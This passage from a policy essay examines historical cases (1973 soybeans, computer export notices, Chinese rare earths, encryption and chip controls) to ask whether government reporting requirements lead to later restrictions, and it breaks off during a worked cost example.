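The US government never collected the quarterly reports it proposed for AI developers, so nobody can say what officials would have done with them. In four other cases, a government both collected information and imposed limits: American soybeans in 1973, high-performance computers from 1998, Chinese rare earths from 2023, and US investment in Chinese technology from 2025. All four include a limit, so we can't use them to estimate how often reporting leads to one, but some provide better evidence about cause than the AI cases do.

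Soybeans don't obviously resemble AI, but they are a useful case because the sequence from reporting to restriction is unusually clear and government auditors recorded much of what officials knew at each step.

| Case | Monitored | Restricted | Interval | Same object? | Information used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | Planned exports | Exports of soybeans and related products | 14 days | Yes | Yes |
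| Computers | Planned sales above a set speed | Sales to which an agency objected | Up to 10 days | Yes | Yes |
| Rare earths | Exports of rare earths | Exports of seven elements | About 17 months | Mostly | No public evidence |
| Investment | Deals below the level of the ban | Deals above it | None | Same kind of deal, different level | No public evidence |

### Soybeans: two weeks from reports to embargo

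By June 1973, American soybeans cost more than three times as much as a year earlier. Peru's catch of anchovies, used to make a competing animal feed, had collapsed, and foreign buyers were turning to the United States, which supplied about 90 percent of internationally traded soybeans. The U.S. government had also frozen retail meat prices, so farmers who could not recover the cost of feed were cutting their herds.

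Officials didn't know how much of the remaining crop exporters had already promised to foreign buyers. On June 13, President Nixon announced a reporting system to find out. According to *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports* (Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, 1983), each exporter had to tell the Commerce Department every week how much grain, soybeans and soybean meal it expected to ship. On June 27, Commerce banned exports of soybeans, cottonseed and their products.

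The total ban lasted only until July 2, when Commerce began licensing exports of half the undelivered amount under each soybean contract and 40 percent under each meal contract. On the same day it restricted 41 other farm products, because it expected foreign buyers to switch to them. It lifted all these controls on October 1, once the new crop had reached the market.

The first reports put soybean exports 6 percent above the Agriculture Department's earlier estimates and meal exports 27 percent above. Commerce based the embargo on these figures, according to GAO's April 1974 report to Congress, *U.S. Actions Needed To Cope With Commodity Shortages*.

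The figures also helped solve a legal problem. Commerce read the export-control statute of the time as letting it restrict a scarce good only if there was a domestic shortage, serious inflation and abnormal foreign demand. For farm products, the Secretary of Agriculture had to agree that the shortage existed. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, a White House economist reported on June 12 that neither department believed it could legally approve immediate controls under that statute. Agriculture had said until June that supplies would last through the season. After the reports came in, its Secretary agreed that soybeans were in short supply, and Commerce used the same statute to impose the embargo.

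This is good evidence for the causal claim, because the restriction relied on the reports and one of the officials who had to consent to it had changed his position. The main rival explanation is that worry about food prices would have led to an embargo anyway. That worry might have led to some kind of limit, since Nixon was also asking Congress for broader powers, but probably not by June 27.

The design claim also has some support. The president's economic advisers began studying export controls in May. On June 11 and 12, a National Security Council staff member prepared plans for both immediate and later controls. In the speech announcing the reporting system, Nixon promised not to let foreign sales "price meat and eggs off the American market". He clearly wanted the option of a limit, but there is little sign that officials had already settled on an embargo. GAO describes a last-minute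 series of informal meetings, held before most of the papers analyzing the options were finished.

### Did officials misread the soybean reports?

Agriculture officials thought the export figures were inflated. They argued that foreign buyers were ordering more than they needed because they expected the government to cut their contracts, and that exporters were registering goods for export that they would eventually resell at home. Commerce admitted that its figures were somewhat exaggerated, but blamed early administrative problems. The two departments still disagreed after Commerce had fixed those problems. Commerce's figures indicated that foreign buyers had already claimed most of the next soybean crop by July, while Agriculture's view implied that there was enough for everyone.

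Commerce later audited ten exporters that accounted for more than 80 percent of the farm exports reported to it. It found mostly clerical mistakes, so the companies seem to have reported their orders honestly. The harder problem was that an order might never become a shipment, since a buyer who expects to receive half of what he orders has good reason to order twice as much.

Brent Scowcroft, a deputy national security adviser, had warned of this on the day of Nixon's speech, saying the speech could set off "a speculative rush on agricultural commodities". Announcing reporting while asking for power to restrict exports therefore probably raised the number that officials then used to justify the embargo, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

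The shortage was real, though officials probably overestimated it. By September, after about two months of controls that had kept some soybeans at home, the country had only 60 million bushels left. Some Agriculture officials considered anything under 100 million scant.

Commerce also moved from reporting to restriction for scrap metal exports that summer. It ordered exporters to report on May 22, learned that 1973 exports were heading for a record 12.4 million tons, and required licenses from July 2. GAO noted that the reporting system warned exporters of a possible restriction and gave them time to collect firm orders before the cutoff date. Exporters of wheat, corn and rice also filed weekly reports, but Commerce did not limit their sales that year.

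How much damage the quick decision did is still debated. farmdoc daily's *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (2025) presents the embargo as a temporary decision that did lasting damage by helping new competitors. The American share of world soybean exports did fall from 80 percent in 1973–74 to 61 percent in 1982–83, according to Lipovsky and colleagues. However, the volume of American exports rose by more than half over the same period, and the American share of Japan's soybean imports grew. A larger American embargo, on farm exports to the Soviet Union in 1980, also contributed to the change in market share.

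### Congress makes monitoring a regular step

Congress concluded that the government had started monitoring exports too late in 1973. The Export Administration Amendments of 1974 required Commerce to monitor exports of a good whenever they contributed, or could contribute, to a shortage or price rise that might seriously harm the economy. Commerce had to publish the results weekly or monthly and analyze them twice a year. In a report reproduced in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Export Administration Amendments of 1974* (1974), a Senate committee said it wanted officials to act before a crisis so they would not again impose controls in the "tardy and hastily conceived manner" of the previous summer.

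Commerce objected that unreliable published estimates could cause speculation. The committee replied that accurate information would reduce the uncertainty that speculation depends on, and that the department would not have to reveal any plans for export controls. This answer overlooks part of what happened in 1973, when the start of reporting was enough on its own to alarm buyers.

A later version of the law, in the U.S. Code (2015), explicitly links monitoring to restriction. It required Commerce to start monitoring early enough to develop policies that would ease a shortage or, if export controls were needed, "to permit imposition of such controls in a timely manner". In this case lawmakers did intend monitoring to prepare for export limits, as the design claim holds, but those limits were only one possible response.

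Farm products have their own reporting system. The Agriculture Department took over weekly reporting in October 1973, and exporters of grain, oilseeds, cotton and some meats still have to file reports under the U.S. Code's *Export reporting and contract sanctity*. GAO's *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978) found that the system had failed to give officials the early warning Congress wanted and did not provide information on prospective sales.

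### Computers: a notice that could become a license application

In 1996, the Clinton administration stopped requiring licenses for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian buyers abroad. Exporters had to determine for themselves whether a buyer was connected with a foreign military or a weapons program. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), one of several GAO reports with that title, describes how several computers went without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China in 1997.

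Congress responded with a notification system that took effect on February 3, 1998. A company that wanted to sell a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to certain countries, including China and Russia, had to notify Commerce first. Officials used MTOPS to apply a single threshold to many different machines, as they do with TPP today.

The law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, gave agencies ten days to object in writing. If any agency objected, the company needed a license for the sale; otherwise, it could go ahead. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explains that civilian sales above 7,000 MTOPS already required a license. The new system therefore mattered most for civilian buyers of computers between the two levels.

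GAO counted the notices for a little over a year, up to March 19, 1999:

- Companies proposed 938 exports.
- Agencies let 828 of them, or 88 percent, proceed without a license.
- They required license applications for 101, or about 11 percent.
- They returned nine notices as incomplete.

Most of the objections concerned the proposed end users, so officials were using the information as Congress intended, to catch doubtful buyers whom exporters had missed or ignored.

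For an individual sale, this case satisfies all three versions of the claim. The notice came first, an agency's reading of it led to the license requirement, and Congress had designed the system to work that way. But the result was much narrower than the one AI companies feared in 2024. An objection affected one sale to one buyer and did not add a new class of computers to the controls, and the company could still apply for a license.

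### The license threshold rose anyway

Over the following years, officials loosened the general limits on computers. The level above which sales to civilian buyers in countries such as China needed a license rose as follows:

| Date | License threshold, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 7,000 |
| December 2000 | 28,000 |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| After the January 2002 announcement | 190,000 |

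The threshold thus rose about 27-fold in four years. GAO (2006) attributes the changes to advances in technology, so the notices don't seem to have been the reason. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the president's justification for the increase he announced in 2002 focused on how widely such computers were available. The report called for a more thorough analysis.

In this case, Congress had required the executive branch to give lawmakers a report justifying the change before relaxing a limit. In November 1999, GAO found that officials had not fully met the reporting requirements for an increase they had planned that July.

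The notices were also poorly suited to setting a threshold. They recorded who wanted a computer and how fast it was, but not how much speed a military would need for a particular purpose. GAO had complained in 1998 that the executive branch had worked this out only for nuclear weapons.

The limit on individual machines also did not account for buyers linking several together. GAO's *Export Controls*, published in December 2000, called the system ineffective because a country could link many slower, uncontrolled computers and exceed the permitted performance. BIS faced a similar problem with its 2026 rule on cloud access and addressed it by counting the chips in linked data centers together.

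Some monitoring continued under the looser limits. In 2004 guidance, BIS told companies to report after shipment on computers above 190,000 MTOPS that they had exported under license. In 2006 the president replaced MTOPS with a new formula.

### Chinese rare earths: the sequence without the evidence

Rare earths are 17 metals used in powerful magnets, lasers and many other products. China dominates their production. In November 2023, its Ministry of Commerce added them to a list of goods whose exporters must report to the government. About 17 months later, on April 4, 2025, the ministry and China's customs agency began requiring export licenses for seven of them (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium), along with related products such as certain magnets.

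Reporting did come before restriction in this case, and the license requirement covered part of what exporters had been reporting. The reports could have helped officials choose the seven elements by showing where foreign buyers were most dependent on China, but there is no public evidence that officials used them for this. Officials also had customs records and closely controlled domestic mining through production quotas, so they may not have needed the reports.

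Trade conflict explains the timing better. China announced the licenses two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs on imports from most of the world. The ministry itself cited national security and international nonproliferation obligations as the reasons for the licenses.

China had also restricted exports of strategic metals before the reporting began. It set quotas on rare-earth exports until 2015, when it dropped them after losing a World Trade Organization case. In August 2023, three months before it required the rare-earth reports, it started requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Officials may have already intended to restrict rare earths next, which would support the design claim, but no published plan shows this.

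On October 9, 2025, China announced license requirements for five more rare earths and for some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material. The requirement for foreign-made products resembled American rules on foreign-made chips. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended the October measures until November 10, 2026. They would apply again from that date unless Beijing extended the suspension. The suspension did not cover the license requirement for the first seven rare earths.

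### Investment in China: reports and bans in one rule

Export controls do not stop an American investor from funding a Chinese company's research. In August 2023, President Biden ordered a program to regulate such investments, and the Treasury Department's rule took effect on January 2, 2025. It bans some deals involving Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and requires investors to notify Treasury of others.

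For AI, part of the dividing line is the training compute of the system that the Chinese company is developing:

- Treasury bans the investment if training uses more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences.
- It requires a notice if training uses more than 10^23 operations but the deal is not banned.

The intended use of a system also matters. For instance, Treasury bans investments in AI meant for military use or mass surveillance, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

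The ban and the notices began on the same day, so no period of monitoring came before the restriction. The notices cover the deals that come closest to the ban without falling under it. An investor generally has 30 days after completing a deal to file a notice, so unlike the computer notice, it doesn't give officials a chance to stop the deal first.

Treasury said the notices would help the government see what Americans were investing in, identify trends across the sector, and develop future policy. This explanation is too general to show that Treasury planned a tighter ban. It fits equally well with leaving the threshold alone or raising it, as officials did with computers.

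The arrangement would make a tighter ban easier to write, because Treasury has already defined the deals that fall just short of the current ban and investors already have to check for them. If officials lowered the threshold for banned AI investments from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, they could use the notices to estimate how many deals the change would affect.

Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act extended the program to more countries and to other technologies, including hypersonic systems, without first putting the new technologies through a period of notices. It does not seem to have moved any class of AI investment from notice to ban. Treasury has 450 days to issue regulations, until March 2027, so the line between notice and ban could still change.

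## When has monitoring not led to restriction, or replaced it?

Officials have also asked about a technology and then not restricted it, or accepted information in place of a ban. The table applies the same five questions to seven full or partial counterexamples to a general rule that monitoring leads to restriction.

| Case | Monitored | Restricted | Interval | Same object? | Information used? |
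|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging technologies | Public views on 14 categories | Some items in at least five | About 6 months to the first | Partly | Little sign of it |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Public and expert views | Apparently nothing | None | – | – |
| Cryptography research | Papers sent in voluntarily | No compulsory review | None | – | – |
| Encryption products | Product designs and sales | Exports, later eased | Limit came first | Yes | Other evidence mattered more |
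| Intrusion software | Comments on a draft rule | A narrower set of exports | About 6 years | Yes | Yes, to narrow the rule |
| H200 chips | Performance, customers, security | Sales to China, later eased | Limit came first | Yes | No public evidence |
| Chips for the UAE | Buyers' suitability | Exports, later eased for some | Limit came first | Yes | Partly |

### Fourteen categories of emerging technology

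The Export Control Reform Act required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. In November 2018, three months after the Act became law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for help. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) was an advance notice, which an agency publishes before drafting a rule, and listed fourteen categories, including AI, biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and brain-computer interfaces.

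BIS has since restricted at least one item in at least five of the notice's categories: AI, biotechnology, microprocessors, quantum technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The controls were often much narrower than the categories. The first AI control, in January 2020, covered software for training neural networks to analyze satellite images.

Individual controls are harder to count because BIS stopped labeling new ones "emerging" or "foundational", a change it confirmed in May 2022, according to National Law Review.

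The public comments probably caused few of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first five in May 2019, but the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on them in December 2018, before the comment period closed. A later rule on semiconductors and gas turbine engines implemented a Wassenaar agreement of December 2021, though the United States controlled more than the agreement required. BIS restricted quantum computers and some aerospace and chip technology without waiting for Wassenaar, but those restrictions matched controls that several partner countries had adopted. BIS seems to have restricted technologies mainly when other governments were ready to do the same.

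Critics in Washington thought BIS was too slow. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, faulted the Commerce Department for asking for comments and then failing to produce the lists the Act called for, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

One explanation for the delay is that the Act doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational", and BIS spent time asking the public what the words should mean. Another is that BIS had a growing workload, including new responsibility for many firearms exports from March 2020 and more controls on Russia and China. GAO reports that some members of Congress doubted whether the bureau had the resources to handle it.

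The law gives BIS reasons to hold back, so an honest review of a technology will sometimes end without a restriction. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, officials must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how effective the control would be.

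Brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a machine with signals from the brain, are the clearest example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singled them out in its *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021), whose title raised the possibility of a limit. More than 15 months later, BIS (2023) said the comments had improved its understanding and announced a two-day conference to learn more. At least five years after the 2021 notice, no export control specific to the technology seems to have followed, so a company that had expected a license requirement soon after the notice would have been wrong. This doesn't show that BIS decided against a control, since it may have moved on to more urgent work.

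### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

In the late 1970s, academics began publishing encryption methods strong enough to worry the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education convened a group of researchers and university representatives to look for a compromise. The group considered a compulsory system backed by statute and rejected it.

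In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold material, and an advisory committee could consider disagreements, but the author was free to publish anyway. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, opposed even this. The government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978.

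Some researchers submitted papers and others didn't. The system never became compulsory, although escalation might have been expected because a powerful agency had a specific fear and regularly received information about what it feared. Compulsory review would have raised serious constitutional problems, and it could not have stopped mathematicians in other countries from making the same discoveries. The voluntary system also let the NSA object to the occasional paper that worried it most, which reduced the need for a law.

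### Encryption software: from licenses to reports

The government was much stricter about products. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated most strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed its approval. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, a secret number that unlocks a message, because each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In 1992 officials agreed to make it easier to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which were short enough that a well-equipped attacker could try them all.

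President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a means for the authorities to obtain a user's key with legal permission. Commerce would check their progress every six months. This monitoring helped officials enforce a policy that companies disliked.

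The policy collapsed within a few years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The permitted products were therefore too weak for many of the banks and businesses that wanted to buy them, and foreign competitors were selling stronger ones. In June 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

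Software companies and civil liberties groups campaigned together against the controls, and more than half of House members sponsored a bill to relax them. A federal appeals court had also ruled against the government's licensing of encryption source code.

In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export encryption products with keys of any length to private customers in all but seven countries, after a one-time technical review. It required companies to report many of these sales twice a year. Developers who published source code usually only had to email the government a copy of the code or its web address.

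Reporting thus replaced most licenses. The government still knew some of what American companies were selling, and the NSA could examine the designs of many products, but officials gave up the power to stop most sales. This differs from the sequence companies feared in 2024, because officials came to value the information as a substitute for control.

The reports did not lead BIS to restore the old restrictions either. It loosened the reporting requirements over the following two decades, and in 2021 it stopped requiring email notice for published source code unless the code used non-standard cryptography.

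Officials relaxed the encryption controls in 2000 because online commerce had made strong encryption necessary for ordinary business, so the controls did more harm and were less useful than before. Foreign availability alone does not explain the change, since foreign encryption had been on sale for years while officials kept the controls.

### Intrusion software: comments that narrowed a control

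A spyware company can sell a government the tools to break into a dissident's phone. In December 2013, Wassenaar's members agreed to control systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", as well as technology for developing it. The term means software that evades a device's defenses to extract data or change how its programs run.

European governments put the control into effect first. BIS published a proposed rule in May 2015 and gave the public 60 days to comment. BIS planned to require licenses for exports to every country except Canada, and to deny licenses by default for products that could use zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws unknown to the software's maker.

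Security researchers explained why this would hurt people who fix software as well as people who attack it. Suppose an American finds a flaw in a program made in Germany. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes code that exploits it and sends the manufacturer an explanation. That explanation could count as controlled technology for developing intrusion software. Showing it to an Indian colleague in the same office could be a deemed export. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses.

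BIS received more than 260 comments and decided to rewrite the rule. In December 2015, 125 members of Congress also asked the White House to reconsider. The United States then went back to Wassenaar, and in 2017 the members agreed to exempt the technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to cyberattacks.

In October 2021, BIS finally issued a rule that created a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception permits most sales to most countries but excludes many sales to foreign governments that the US government considers risky. The restriction still targeted the spyware trade but affected ordinary security work much less.

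This case is unusually good evidence that collecting information can weaken a restriction. BIS's draft shows what it would probably have done without the comments, and the later rule fixed the problems that commenters described. It also mattered that BIS took comments before the rule took effect. If it had issued an interim final rule in 2015, researchers would have had to apply for licenses while they argued against it.

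The comments described to officials the cost of a restriction, while the reports that AI developers would have filed in 2024 would mostly have described capabilities and risks. A government has more reason to act on risks if it hears only about them.

### Chips for China: notice, license, then testing

BIS's October 2023 rule extended the license requirement for Chinese buyers to weaker chips, but it also let exporters of some chips give notice instead, under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exception covers data-center chips just below the main limit, and chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are not meant for data centers, such as the most powerful gaming cards. After receiving notice of a shipment to China, the government has 25 days to decide whether the shipment may proceed under the exception, according to Mondaq. The arrangement resembles the computer notices of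 1998.

Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H20, that needed neither a license nor a notice. Its TPP was about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the exception would have applied to a chip of its type. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China now required a license. Five days later, it said the requirement would last indefinitely. MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025) reports that the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

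The restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip had no obvious monitoring step. The chip was below the threshold for notifying the government, so officials did not learn about it through that system. Nvidia had reduced the chip's computing speed but kept its fast memory, which is useful for running AI models. The government based the new requirement on how fast a chip exchanges data with memory and with other chips.

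Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The government soon began granting licenses, in July according to Fortune (2025) and in August according to Nvidia. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the H20 under those licenses.

In January 2026, BIS went further and replaced its presumption of denial for the H200, a much more powerful chip, with case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached detailed conditions to the laboratory tests and customer checks that it requires in return:

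- The laboratory may test a sample from each batch, and it cannot have a financial interest in the sale.
- The exporter must describe the customer's physical security.
- If the customer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

An application is still reviewed under a presumption of denial if it includes neither the required certifications nor a promise to supply them before export. The same presumption applies to applications to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even for the same chip.

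Testing and customer checks have therefore replaced near-automatic refusal for one group of sales. A laboratory can measure the H200's speed, but BIS depends largely on the exporter and the Chinese customer for information about who uses the chip in China and how.

The quality of the government's review is also in doubt. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Kessler publicly argued that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

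License records give some idea of the scale. In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published information from Nvidia's and AMD's applications. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. By number of chips, the approved total is over 17 times the national allocation the diffusion rule would have given a country such as India. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

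Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

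By then the United States had loosened its export limit, and the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

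Mast's disclosure also shows that when BIS accepts information instead of denying licenses, the arrangement may not be permanent. Exporters gave BIS the details to get their licenses. Congress can now use those details to argue for stricter rules, though it is too early to know whether it will.

### License-free chips for approved buyers in the UAE

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) received a broader concession. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on July 10, kept the license requirement for advanced chips going there but exempted three sets of buyers:

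- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42, an Emirati AI company, and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. BIS says they must apply to keep it if they have not become US companies by then. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

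BIS now in effect reviews the buyer rather than each shipment. It cites the UAE's own export control system and an American export control officer stationed there as grounds for trust. Approved buyers must still obey the end-use and end-user rules, which have included the cloud control since November 2026.

This case is weaker evidence than the encryption case that monitoring can replace denial, because the UAE offered more than information. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, and also cited the country's military cooperation with the United States. A government with less money or a less useful location might offer equally good monitoring and still not get the same terms.

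### When do officials hold back?

Foreign availability is the most common feature of these cases. American encryption companies had hundreds of foreign competitors by 1999, and security researchers work in many countries. BIS has to consider foreign development before it controls an emerging technology. Officials also raised the license threshold for high-performance computers as faster machines became common. But the H200 was still more powerful than most of what Chinese companies could buy at home, and China had no equal substitute in large numbers. Competition still mattered, because officials loosened that control partly in the hope of keeping Chinese customers dependent on American products.

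Encryption and intrusion software are easy to copy, which helps explain why monitoring replaced restriction or did not lead to it. Once a method is public, requiring an export license cannot make it secret again, and the rule mainly burdens people who obey it. The same reasoning led NTIA in 2024 to recommend monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. It doesn't apply to chips, which are hard to make and which officials can stop at a border.

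Organized opposition preceded most of the reversals. Software companies fought the encryption rules, researchers fought the 2015 proposal, and Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before BIS relaxed its policy on the H200. Industry protests also preceded the withdrawal of the diffusion rule. Yet opposition has often failed for years, as it did with encryption, and BIS published the diffusion rule despite companies' objections. Opposition seems to work best when opponents can show that the restriction harms something the government also wants, such as safer software or a larger market for American chips.

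Brain-computer interfaces fit none of these explanations neatly. The technology was young, few companies were selling it, and no rival's use of it had become a crisis, so officials had little to gain from acting quickly. A lack of urgency may be the most common reason an inquiry ends without a restriction, and it leaves little evidence because agencies seldom announce that they have lost interest.

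Officials can also reverse some concessions more easily than others. BIS can revoke a testing laboratory's approval at any time, let G42's exemption expire or refuse the next application for H200s. It has no comparable way to recover encryption code that millions of people have already downloaded.

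## Does collecting information make restriction more likely?

Whether collecting information makes restriction more likely depends on what officials would have done without it. If they would have left a technology alone, reports can only raise the chance of a restriction. If they were about to restrict it, reports may lead them to wait or to write a narrower rule, as the comments on intrusion software did after 2015. We can't directly observe what officials would have done, but we can ask how information might lead to a restriction and what evidence each route would leave.

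### How reports could lead to a restriction

Collecting information might lead to restrictions by revealing a danger that officials didn't know about. If so, we would expect officials to restrict only the goods with alarming reports, and some officials to change their minds after seeing the figures. The summer of 1973 fits this explanation well. The Secretary of Agriculture accepted that soybeans were scarce only after the export reports came in. Exporters of wheat, corn and rice filed similar reports, and Commerce did not restrict their sales. The explanation fails if officials act before any reports arrive, or would have acted whatever the reports contained.

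Nuclear inspections offer a similar case. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear program in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency then inspected, found Iran in violation of its treaty obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The inspectors' findings contributed to the sanctions, but outsiders had prompted the inspections, much as Amazon's researchers alerted the US government to the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The agency cannot impose sanctions itself, so a wish to use its own powers does not explain the sanctions.

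Monitoring can also make a later restriction easier to enforce. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) uses the example of gun registration. Registration gives police a list of homes to search if the government later bans guns, and it may give them grounds for a search warrant. This can make a ban more likely even if nobody's opinion of guns changes.

Volokh, a law professor, illustrates the effect with street cameras. Suppose 60 percent of voters want cameras with face recognition, 20 percent want cameras without it, and 20 percent want no cameras. If 30 percent of each group that wants cameras thinks they cost too much, a proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42 percent of the vote and fails, but a proposal for plain cameras gets 56 percent and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, a proposal to add face recognition at no extra cost gets 60 percent.

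BIS does not put its rules to a vote, and Volokh did not look closely at agency decisions. But an existing threshold or reporting system could reduce officials' objections to a new limit in the same way. If so, we would expect such tools to reappear in later rules, and officials to be slower to restrict similar technologies that lack them. The 10^26 threshold did reappear in the diffusion rule. However, the cloud control took its definitions from earlier chip restrictions, so a restriction can supply the tools for the next one just as a reporting rule can.

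Trained staff are another such resource. If they make restriction more likely, restrictions should expand after an agency hires people to monitor. GAO found that funded positions at BIS rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but 104 of the 182 new positions went to a new office for the communications supply chain. The branch that writes export rules and reviews licenses went from 217 positions to 218. BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 chip controls in those years, so it did not need many more rule-writers to expand them. Its enforcement branch grew by 44 percent, partly because its work on China and Russia had already increased.

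An agency may also favor restrictions because they increase its own importance. If so, the office that gathers the information should press for limits while other departments resist. The new supply-chain office banned some internet-connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian parts in January 2025, but countering foreign threats had been its job from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* describes a standing unit that identifies technologies essential to national security and helps the bureau control them. Yet the bureau seems to have needed more pushing than an agency eager for power normally would. Critics accused it of moving too slowly on such technologies, though Pelter (2021), testifying for the bureau, told a congressional commission that it had used all the tools the 2018 Act gave it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said that the Treasury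 and the National Security Council had written and directed its 2026 cloud rule.

### One worry behind both steps

Officials worried about a technology may ask questions about it and later restrict it, even if the answers tell them nothing new. In Volokh's own example, confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he acknowledges that it is impossible to be sure registration helped cause it.

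This explanation predicts that officials will also restrict things they never monitored, and that events will determine the timing more than reports do. Both happened with chips. The U.S. government restricted Nvidia's H20 although it had not required exporters to notify it of sales, and it restricted cloud access without ever collecting the customer reports it had proposed. China's rare-earth licenses came two days after new American tariffs. The best evidence against the explanation would be two technologies that worried officials equally, where officials monitored only one and restricted only that one. The AI cases include no such pair.

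Worry about China therefore explains the chip restrictions better than any reporting program does. Both explanations can be partly true, since worry may determine whether officials restrict something and information may determine how much they restrict it. Volokh also notes that a first step sometimes makes a second one less likely. Voluntary review of cryptography papers probably had that effect.

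### The value of waiting

Officials may have a good reason to monitor first even if they have no restriction in mind. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the decision to develop land such as a wilderness. A government cannot undo the decision to build, but if it waits, it may learn how much the land is worth and can still build later. Preserving the land therefore has extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, even for a government that doesn't mind risk.

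Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It requires uncertainty, an action that is hard to undo, and a chance to learn while waiting. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A company that builds a factory it can't resell gives up the option of waiting for better information, so the factory should earn enough to cover that loss as well as its construction cost. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how the two ideas are related.

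This argument favors whichever choice officials can reverse more easily, which is not always waiting to restrict. Nobody can recall model weights after publication, which is a reason to restrict early if the weights may be dangerous. But foreign customers who switch to another supplier may not come back, as American soybean farmers feared after 1973, which is a reason to wait.

### A worked example

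Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous. Restricting a harmless technology costs 10 units, and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted costs 40. Officials can also monitor first, which costs 1, and if the technology proves dangerous the delay costs a further 5. The average losses are:

Restrict now: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Never restrict: 0.2 × 40 = 8

Monitor with perfect information: 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2

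Restricting now and never restricting are equally bad, and that is when information is most valuable. But real monitoring makes mistakes. Suppose it detects 80 percent of dangers and raises a false alarm for 25 percent of harmless technologies, and officials restrict whenever there is an alarm. Their average loss has four parts:

- monitoring: 1
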